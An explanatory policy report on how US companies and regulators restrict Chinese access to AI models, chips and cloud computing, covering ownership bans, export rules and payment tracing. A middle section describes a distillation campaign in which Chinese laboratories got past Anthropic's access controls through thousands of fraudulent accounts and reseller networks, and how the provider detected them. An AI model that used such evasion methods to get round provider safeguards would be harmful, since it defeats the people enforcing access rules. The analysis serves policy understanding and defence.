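According to Wiseman and Tang, the proposal applies only to investments above $50,000 and excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases. So if Moonshot completes its planned listing in Hong Kong, Americans could probably buy its shares on the exchange even while the Treasury barred them from investing in it privately.

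## How do American AI companies exclude Chinese-owned customers, and does it work?

An American AI company can refuse Chinese-owned customers without a law requiring it. Anthropic refuses them wherever they operate. OpenAI and Google don't serve mainland China directly, but in July 2026 they confirmed selling to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore. Refusal probably works on companies that sign up under their own names, but it has worked much less well on Chinese laboratories that hid their identities. Nobody knows how much hidden use the American companies have missed.

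### From blocking places to blocking owners

The older method is to block users by location. A customer's internet address, phone number and bank card each usually indicate a country, so software can turn away most users in China without anyone looking into who they are.

OpenAI had never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many developers there used its API anyway until it began blocking them in July 2024. Chinese coders "shrugged" and switched to open-source models, mostly Meta's at the time, according to *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), a New York Times story published in The Star. Customers in China could also still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them on its own cloud platform and said then that its service to those customers had not changed.

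Blocking by location also misses a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. If a Beijing company opens a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary's staff, bank and internet connection can all be in Singapore, and nothing in its requests shows who owns it. Anthropic found that Chinese companies were using Claude through such subsidiaries even though its terms already barred use in China, so it added its ownership test on 4 September 2025.

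Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it finds out who owns a customer. Alibaba's Singapore office is easy to recognise if it signs up as Alibaba, but a small software company owned by a holding company is much harder to classify. The previous section's examples show that even full information about its owners may not settle whether the restriction covers it.

Many customers buy Claude from a cloud company such as Amazon rather than from Anthropic. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the rule applies to these customers too. The cloud company holds the customer's account and receives the payment, so Anthropic presumably has to rely on it for much of the work of checking who owns the customer.

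Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the company expected to lose revenue "in the low hundreds of millions of dollars" because of the policy. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, that was 4% to 6% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion a year. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the amount at "several hundred million dollars" in a statement quoted by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. Neither figure comes with a breakdown or a time period. Amodei was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so he had a reason to stress what the company had given up.

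Anthropic could estimate its lost revenue, even roughly, only if it already knew of Chinese-owned customers who were paying it large sums. So the policy probably removed many of them, although some may have come back under other names.

### What the other companies do

Anthropic was the first American AI company to adopt such a rule. Three months later, in December 2025, its witness at a Senate hearing testified that no other developer of the most advanced models barred majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide (Chhabra, 2025).

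In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, stresses that the sales were legal. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases. According to the Italian daily Il Sole 24 Ore, the news revived a US debate about whether the limits on chip exports should also cover AI models.

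InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, gives the fullest account of how the companies defended themselves. OpenAI said it offers no direct access in China, but allows companies with Chinese owners or managers to use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. It said it does not refuse service because of a company's nationality alone. Google said it sells in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and acknowledged that restrictions based only on geography are easy to get around.

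In June, OpenAI had already suspended API access for one group of these customers, users affiliated with Alibaba, because it suspected them of distillation. It also informed the American government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it.

The suspension can support either side. OpenAI could see what the users were doing and cut them off, which is how its policy is supposed to work. But by then the users had presumably collected some of the answers they wanted, and OpenAI has not published how many. Under Anthropic's policy, Alibaba's subsidiaries could not have used the service openly, though they might have tried to use it secretly.

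Amazon and Microsoft both sell models from several developers on their clouds, so whether a customer is accepted can depend on which model it chooses. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary asked Amazon for Claude, Anthropic's rule should lead Amazon to refuse. OpenAI's policy would not by itself rule out selling the subsidiary an OpenAI model through Microsoft, so that sale would depend on Microsoft's own terms.

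### The February 2026 distillation report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether exclusion works. The company accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the traffic to the laboratory |
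|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Details attached to the requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image understanding, and the use of software tools and computers | Details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request details and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its published product plans |

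The laboratories obtained Claude's answers, not its weights, but a developer can train its own model to imitate good answers. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against criteria, and a developer can use such scores to reward its model for better work. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces worked examples for another model to learn from. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well.

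Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with "high confidence". It compared internet addresses, request details and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. The content of the requests also helped identify the laboratories. A single request to analyse some data looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious.

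This is better evidence than a general impression that a Chinese model sounds like Claude. But Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and it published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to the laboratories or whether it counted some innocent traffic.

The laboratories gained access through commercial resellers, which run large networks of accounts and spread requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, so the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how well the exclusion works.

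The MiniMax case shows that a company can detect a campaign, but that detection may do little to stop it. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax still had access and moved almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, a shift Anthropic was able to measure.

Anthropic responded by improving detection and tightening identity checks for the account types that the networks exploited most, including education, security research and start-up accounts. It also began sharing warning signs with other AI labs and cloud companies, and developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. It has published no later count that would show how well these measures worked.

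All three laboratories are based in China, so Anthropic's ban on use in China excluded them even before the company adopted the ownership rule. The ownership rule stops Chinese-owned companies from openly getting access through a foreign subsidiary. By itself, it doesn't stop them from using accounts in false names, and it may push some companies to do so. Anthropic doesn't give dates for the campaigns, so it is impossible to tell how much of the traffic came after September 2025.

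The 24,000 accounts also don't show what share of hidden use Anthropic caught. The true number might be 25,000 or 250,000. If Anthropic reports 50,000 next time, evasion may have doubled or detection may have improved. The methods Anthropic describes work best on large, repetitive campaigns. They would be less likely to catch a Chinese-owned company that uses a few accounts for ordinary office work, and only the ownership rule excludes that kind of customer.

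### How much did the answers help?

These volumes are small next to the text that developers use to train large models. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. At $15 per million output tokens, the answers would have cost about $100,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, at the same length, would have cost $4,500, which is less than the bookkeeping start-up's monthly bill for Kimi K3. Long inputs, which are common in coding, could make the real costs several times higher.

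A small share of the tokens can still have a large effect. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of ordinary text, then use a much smaller set of chosen examples and scored tasks to teach it to reason, write code or use tools. Claude's answers would be useful mostly in the second stage. Because the cost is low, raising prices would do little to discourage a laboratory, and Anthropic would lose very little revenue by excluding it.

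Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It did not publish a measurement of how much any model improved. Training the same model with and without Claude's answers could measure this, but only the laboratories have the data to do so for their own models.

Whether the laboratories did something wrong is a separate dispute. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the case within a long argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. It objects that the laboratories used false accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on China.

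### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". The public evidence is thin. According to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios presented no proof that Fable's outputs were used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

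Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out on X that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out about two weeks later. Xian joked that if the accusation were true, Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in a record 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The timing does make it very unlikely that Fable's answers were behind most of Kimi K3's training. A model that large takes far longer than two weeks to train, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable returned on 1 July. But Xian's dates leave out the earlier period when customers could use Fable, before Anthropic suspended it in June under a government order. If Moonshot had hidden accounts, it could have collected answers then and used them in the last stage of training. It could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had accused it in February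 of doing.

That earlier accusation makes it more plausible that Moonshot tried to distil Fable, but it is not evidence that Moonshot did so, because Anthropic published the February report before it released Fable 5. To support the new claim, the government or Anthropic would need to show similar records for Fable, dated early enough for Moonshot to have used the answers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, takes a position between the two sides. Writing as thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, he thinks distillation from Claude is "clearly part of the story", with much of it probably from Fable, but nowhere near the whole story. He argues that Moonshot would distill Claude even if it helped only a little. He also thinks that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical work, where it performs about as well as one would expect for its size. If so, there is no sudden jump that only Fable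 could explain, but the model could still contain distilled abilities, particularly if earlier Chinese models did too.

The Chinese government's answer was less consistent than Xian's. The Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a note accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

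Other critics objected to the word "theft". Shen reports that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's outputs are not under copyright. But even if nobody owns Claude's answers, a customer that lies about its identity to get them has broken Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic is entitled to close its account.

Excluding Chinese laboratories from Claude may also matter less as other models improve. In *How distillation is used today*, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert observes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer can distil without using the Claude or GPT APIs. He adds that this makes it harder to dismiss open-weight models as copies of closed ones, because the teacher could have been another open model. A company's access policy can't prevent that kind of distillation. However,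 MiniMax's haste to reach the newest Claude suggests that in early 2026 at least one laboratory still thought the best closed model was worth the effort.

### Can companies do this better than governments?

Companies can act faster than the government. Anthropic announced its ownership rule 25 days before BIS's Affiliates Rule took effect. BIS suspended its rule six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce, while Anthropic's stayed in force. American negotiators can't offer Beijing the suspension of a company's rule, and the company can change the rule in a day when customers find a way around it. InternetUA reports that in early July 2026 Anthropic admitted its ban was hard to enforce and began closing some of the workarounds.

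An AI company can also see how its customers use its models. BIS can learn that a Singapore company has a Chinese parent, but it would not know that hundreds of accounts were sending Claude almost identical questions unless Anthropic told it. After the accusation against Moonshot, Semafor's technology editor argued that the United States cannot stop software at the border and should rely on "hardening your own defenses". Much of the defense against distillation has to come from the companies that run the models.

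But each company controls only its own service. When Anthropic stopped selling to Alibaba's foreign subsidiaries, OpenAI and Google could still sell to them. A customer cut off this way can switch to another American model, and Anthropic loses the revenue to a rival. The policy still makes sense if Claude is clearly better at something that matters, or if Anthropic doesn't want to help such customers. It is much less effective at keeping strong AI away from the Chinese military, because a company with military customers can buy a similar model elsewhere.

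OpenAI's approach avoids that loss of customers, and there is also a security argument for it. A Chinese-owned company with an account in its own name is easier to watch than one that buys through a reseller, and OpenAI can suspend it if it starts to distil, though the benefit depends on how quickly OpenAI notices. Monitoring requests would not address Anthropic's other concern, that Chinese law might compel a well-behaved subsidiary to share what it has built, because the requests would not reveal this.

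Anthropic's motives are mixed too. In its announcement, it warns that Chinese companies could use Claude "to compete globally" with American and allied technology companies, which include Anthropic. A company that decides which customers are a security risk could use the same power to keep out competitors. The distillation report also supports limits on chips, which Anthropic already favoured, because the company argues that they restrict distillation as well as ordinary training.

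The commercial motive does not fully explain the policy. Anthropic could have protected its models and lost little revenue by barring only rival AI developers. But it also refuses Chinese-owned shops, banks and game studios that have no plans to build a model. Those customers probably accounted for much of the revenue it gave up, and many of them pose no obvious danger.

Anthropic has since described its controls more cautiously. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing warned investors that its measures for complying with export rules had not always been effective, and that third parties had circumvented its controls. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage does not show how often this happened. But it matches the February report, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to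 exaggerate the problem to prospective shareholders.

The filing also lists new government limits on serving customers linked to China as a business risk. Such limits could bring Anthropic more paperwork, and penalties for mistakes that now only breach its own policy. But a general ban on majority Chinese-owned customers would make OpenAI and Google give up sales that Anthropic stopped making in 2025.

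## How does the United States restrict cloud computing for Chinese-headquartered companies?

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. The rule controls chips rather than models, so it mainly affects chip sellers and data centre owners, not model developers such as Anthropic.

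### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

American export controls cover goods, software and technical information. A seller needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to China, or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else, so a Beijing developer cannot avoid the controls by taking delivery in Kuala Lumpur. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there depend on American technology.

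In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. If a Malaysian company bought 1,000 Nvidia chips and rented them over the internet to a Beijing developer, the chips stayed in Malaysia and the rental needed no licence.

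BIS warned in May 2025 that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial developers could still rent cloud computing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 an American agency was studying how they did so, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

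### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

The Commerce Department's first step, in January 2024, was a proposal to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have had to collect details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version.

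The proposal would have left much of the gap open. A Chinese developer that gave its real name could have kept renting unless the department took further action against it. A Malaysian company renting out its own chips, rather than reselling an American cloud service, would not have had to check its customers. A narrower version of the idea took effect in a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register. An export qualifies for a licence under that rule only if the company receiving the chips screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

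Congress has considered a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act. The current export control law, from 2018, gives BIS power over exports, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed another in January 2026. That version was still not law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among upcoming legislation. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

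### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the bill. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department relied on the 2018 law to skip the usual consultation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

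The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, the change comes from an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip.

BIS lacks the power that the Remote Access Security Act would give it, so it attached the licence requirement to the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Iran or North Korea. Export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot protect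 itself simply by not asking how the chips will be used.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. Under export law, a change in an item's user or use can count as a transfer even if the item never moves. If a data centre's Japanese tenant leaves and a Chinese company takes over enough of its chips, the owner needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that this holds even if the owner had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, although export rules often exempt foreign products with little American content.

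Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This seems to mean that the owner could be blocked from buying more chips, rather than fined for keeping its existing tenant. BIS may have chosen the milder penalty because continuing an existing rental doesn't transfer any chips or change how they are used.

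### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to the companies covered by the rule. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. A data centre's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

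The figures below use Nvidia's advertised speeds. The figures for Rubin, the company's newest generation, are ranges because Nvidia advertises a lower speed for training than for inference.

| Chip | Speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin | 35,000 to 50,000 (4-bit) | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 85 |

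Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, so a single rack could be enough to exceed the limit.

The limit still leaves a Chinese developer with a useful amount of computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train. Running at 40% of their full 16-bit speed, a typical rate, 757 H100s could do that in about four months. But the leading American developers train on clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more, so a company limited to 757 H100s could not compete with them at the frontier.

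A developer might try to get around the limit by renting from several data centres. BIS therefore counts "linked data centres" together towards the limit. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should work fairly well against training, because chips training one model together must constantly exchange data over fast connections.

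Inference is easier to divide than training. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies and send a fifth of its customers' requests to each. It isn't clear whether this would make the five sites "linked". SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training at home and running inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's work.

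It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies". A data centre with ten Chinese tenants, each using 100 H100s, would be well within the limit on the first reading but over it on the second, so a cautious owner would count the tenants' combined computing power.

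### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Johor. Since 2025 it has rented 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer. The rule applies because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is headquartered in China and 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP.

The owner has until 17 February to get a licence, cut the tenant's allocation to 757 chips or end the contract. BIS will judge applications case by case, with no stated presumption of denial. It could plausibly approve some, since the government has licensed exports to China itself of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100.

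Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| Change to the example | Does the data centre need a licence to serve the tenant? |
|---|---|
| The tenant rents 700 chips instead of 1,000 | No, because the total is about 11.1 million TPP |
| The tenant rents 700 chips in Johor and 300 at a linked site in Thailand | Yes, because BIS adds the two sites together |
| The tenant uses all 1,000 chips to recommend products to online shoppers | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
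| The tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Singapore | No, even if the founders are Chinese |
| An American company owns the data centre | Yes |

The exception for recommender systems covers the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers this software less of a security threat than advanced AI models. But a company like ByteDance needs chips both to recommend videos and to train chatbots, and the same chips can do either. The owner in Johor might have to take the tenant's word for how it uses the chips, or monitor the tenant's work more closely than a business customer would normally accept.

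The licence test depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but BIS also expects data centre owners to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

### Licences for five more countries

If the owner in Johor wants to buy more advanced chips, a second rule now requires the seller to get a licence, whoever the owner's tenants are. The rule covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might pass the chips on to an unauthorised buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other measures.

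Chips going to American-headquartered companies in the five countries are exempt from this second requirement if the sellers file reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian competitor there would need. Microsoft would still need a licence to provide a Chinese tenant with more than 12 million TPP.

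SemiAnalysis has published some evidence that restricted chips are being diverted to China. Nanos and colleagues say the firm's data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. They also point out that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it ships them, so the gap suggests that many servers reach China through other countries. Shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

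This evidence is only suggestive, because the trade category also includes ordinary servers that China can import legally, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate relies on private data that outsiders cannot check. If the estimate is roughly right, a limit on rentals abroad would not affect a large stock of chips already inside China.

Suppliers reacted quickly to the new rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centre owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure covers only about the first two weeks,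 and some of the delayed business may go ahead once BIS starts issuing licences.

### Megaspeed

The best-known company in this trade is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 after seeing signs that it might have routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its own "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials also carried out an inspection and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Johnson mentions reports that Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

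The investigation became a political scandal in November 2026, when leaks revealed a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned but has since returned. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and delayed a proposed Entity List entry for months although Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to act. By then, the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case and was continuing a criminal investigation, according to a New York Times report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

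BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in late November. ChinaTechNews describes one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS named each company separately. Because the Affiliates Rule is suspended, listing Megaspeed alone would not have covered its subsidiaries. Sellers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

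BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not say in the notice that any diversion took place.

Sending the chips to China without a licence was already illegal, so if Megaspeed did that, the problem was enforcement rather than a gap in the rules. Renting them to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia, however, was widely considered legal until November. Rhodium describes the investigation as concerning the supply of American computing to Chinese customers, which could include either.

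Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the timing, but the government had been studying overseas rentals since at least August. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to process licences under the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

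### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule has also raised doubts about whether earlier deals were legal. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that exporters already need a licence to supply advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China. That phrase could cover only chips that a Chinese-headquartered company buys, or it could also cover chips that a Malaysian company buys to rent to a Chinese company. If the broader reading is correct, many past sales may have been illegal.

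The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Wiley, another law firm, thinks export controls did not previously stop data centres from providing remote access to users in countries where the chips themselves would need a licence. It adds that the new rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it.

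The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 would help a data centre owner that leased spare capacity to a Chinese customer. They would offer less protection to a company that sold chips for a building designed from the start for a particular Chinese developer, because they concerned the computing service rather than the sale of the chips. However, giving existing services 90 days to apply for a licence would be odd if BIS thought all of them had been illegal all along. The dispute could matter for years, because the government can generally bring export cases up to five years after a violation.

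### Does the rule cover customers who buy inference?

Some of the rule's wording could cover a customer that buys answers from a model instead of renting chips. The rule applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and BIS mentions running advanced models as well as training them. Models need chips to produce answers, so a Chinese-owned company that buys answers from a host in Singapore arguably gets indirect access to that host's chips.

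But such a customer doesn't choose what the chips do, and it shares them with thousands of other customers. BIS has also historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. A host could argue that using a model through an API is much the same.

Most customers use far too little computing to reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that eight Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same TPP as H100s, could generate about 14,800 tokens a second. At that rate, 757 chips could generate around 3.6 trillion tokens a month. Some of the chips' time would go to processing input, so it would take roughly 9,000 customers the size of the bookkeeping start-up to keep them all busy. A larger model such as Kimi K3 needs more computing per token, so it would take fewer customers, but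 still far more than one.

Distillation would also fall below the threshold. Anthropic's February report covered 16 million exchanges with Claude. If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 757 chips generating tokens at DeepSeek's rate could have produced them all in about six hours.

The answer could be different for a very large customer that reserves a fixed group of chips to run a model only for itself. That arrangement is close to renting the chips, and the host would know how many it had set aside.

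The rule applies more clearly when a Chinese developer rents chips abroad to sell inference. If Moonshot rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to answer its own customers' requests, the data centre is providing computing to Moonshot and needs a licence. If a Singapore host instead runs Kimi K3 for its own customers and pays Moonshot a share of the revenue, the host can argue that the computing is for those customers. BIS might answer that the host is also running the chips "for" Moonshot, particularly if Moonshot sends it the customers. Unless BIS takes that view, Moonshot has another reason to seek revenue-sharing deals.

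### Data centres inside the United States

The rule leaves a large gap because a chip that an American data centre buys and keeps in the United States is not an export, even if someone in Beijing uses it over the internet. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS restrict such remote use as well.

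Rhodium considers a scenario in which the government uses that gap to channel Chinese demand through the large American cloud companies. It compares this with strictly enforcing controls on rentals and smuggling and ending H200 sales to China. The table shows Rhodium's estimates of how many times as much computing the United States would have as Chinese companies in 2030.

| Policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
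|---|---|---|
| Chinese rentals through American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls make a much bigger difference if production at Chinese factories grows slowly. If it grows quickly, strict controls leave the United States with the same lead in 2030 as the permissive policy would if production grew slowly. The strict scenario combines three measures, so these estimates don't show how much the November rule would achieve by itself. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is more likely than either, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation.

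## Why are payments and owners hard to trace?

A payment restriction works only if someone can tell that money is going to a restricted company, and an ownership restriction requires knowing who owns the customer. Several companies usually each hold part of this information. A bank has a clear legal duty to check payments, but it often knows the least about what its customer bought.

### Following one payment

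Suppose the bookkeeping start-up buys its $6,000 of Kimi K3 tokens by card through the router OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers buy credits in advance and the router deducts the cost of each request from their balance. The $6,000 might cover 500,000 requests at 1.2 cents each, with 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens per request. The router's fee brings the total to about $6,300, and the start-up's bank sees only a payment of that amount to an American software company.

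The table assumes that OpenRouter sends the requests to Moonshot's own API and pays Moonshot for many customers at once.

| Party | What it can see | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up | Its payment to the router, and which provider answered | Who owns the provider |
| Its bank and the card network | The router's name, the amount and the date | Which models the start-up used |
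| OpenRouter | The customer's account, and the provider and cost of each request | Who ultimately owns the customer |
| OpenRouter's bank | A large payment to the provider | Which customers the money came from |
| Moonshot | The requests, and a payment from the router | Which company sent each request |

Only OpenRouter can connect the start-up's money to Moonshot. The bank would see the same charge if the start-up had spent all its credits on Claude. The date of the charge is little help either, because a customer can buy credits in January and use them in June. To enforce a payment ban, the government would need OpenRouter's records.

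Stripe, which processes card payments for OpenRouter, has agreed to buy the router. One company could soon see both the customer's payment and the provider that earned it.

A bank can see even less when its customer buys through a large cloud platform. Databricks, an American data company, sells Moonshot's models as a "first party offering", which suggests that it bills for them as it does for its own services. Any payment from Databricks to Moonshot would depend on a contract that neither the customer nor its bank sees.

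### Why checking names isn't enough

Banks enforce sanctions mostly with software that compares the names on a payment with the names on OFAC's list. If OFAC listed Moonshot, the start-up's payment to OpenRouter would produce no match, because it names only the start-up and OpenRouter. OpenRouter would have to stop the money from going any further.

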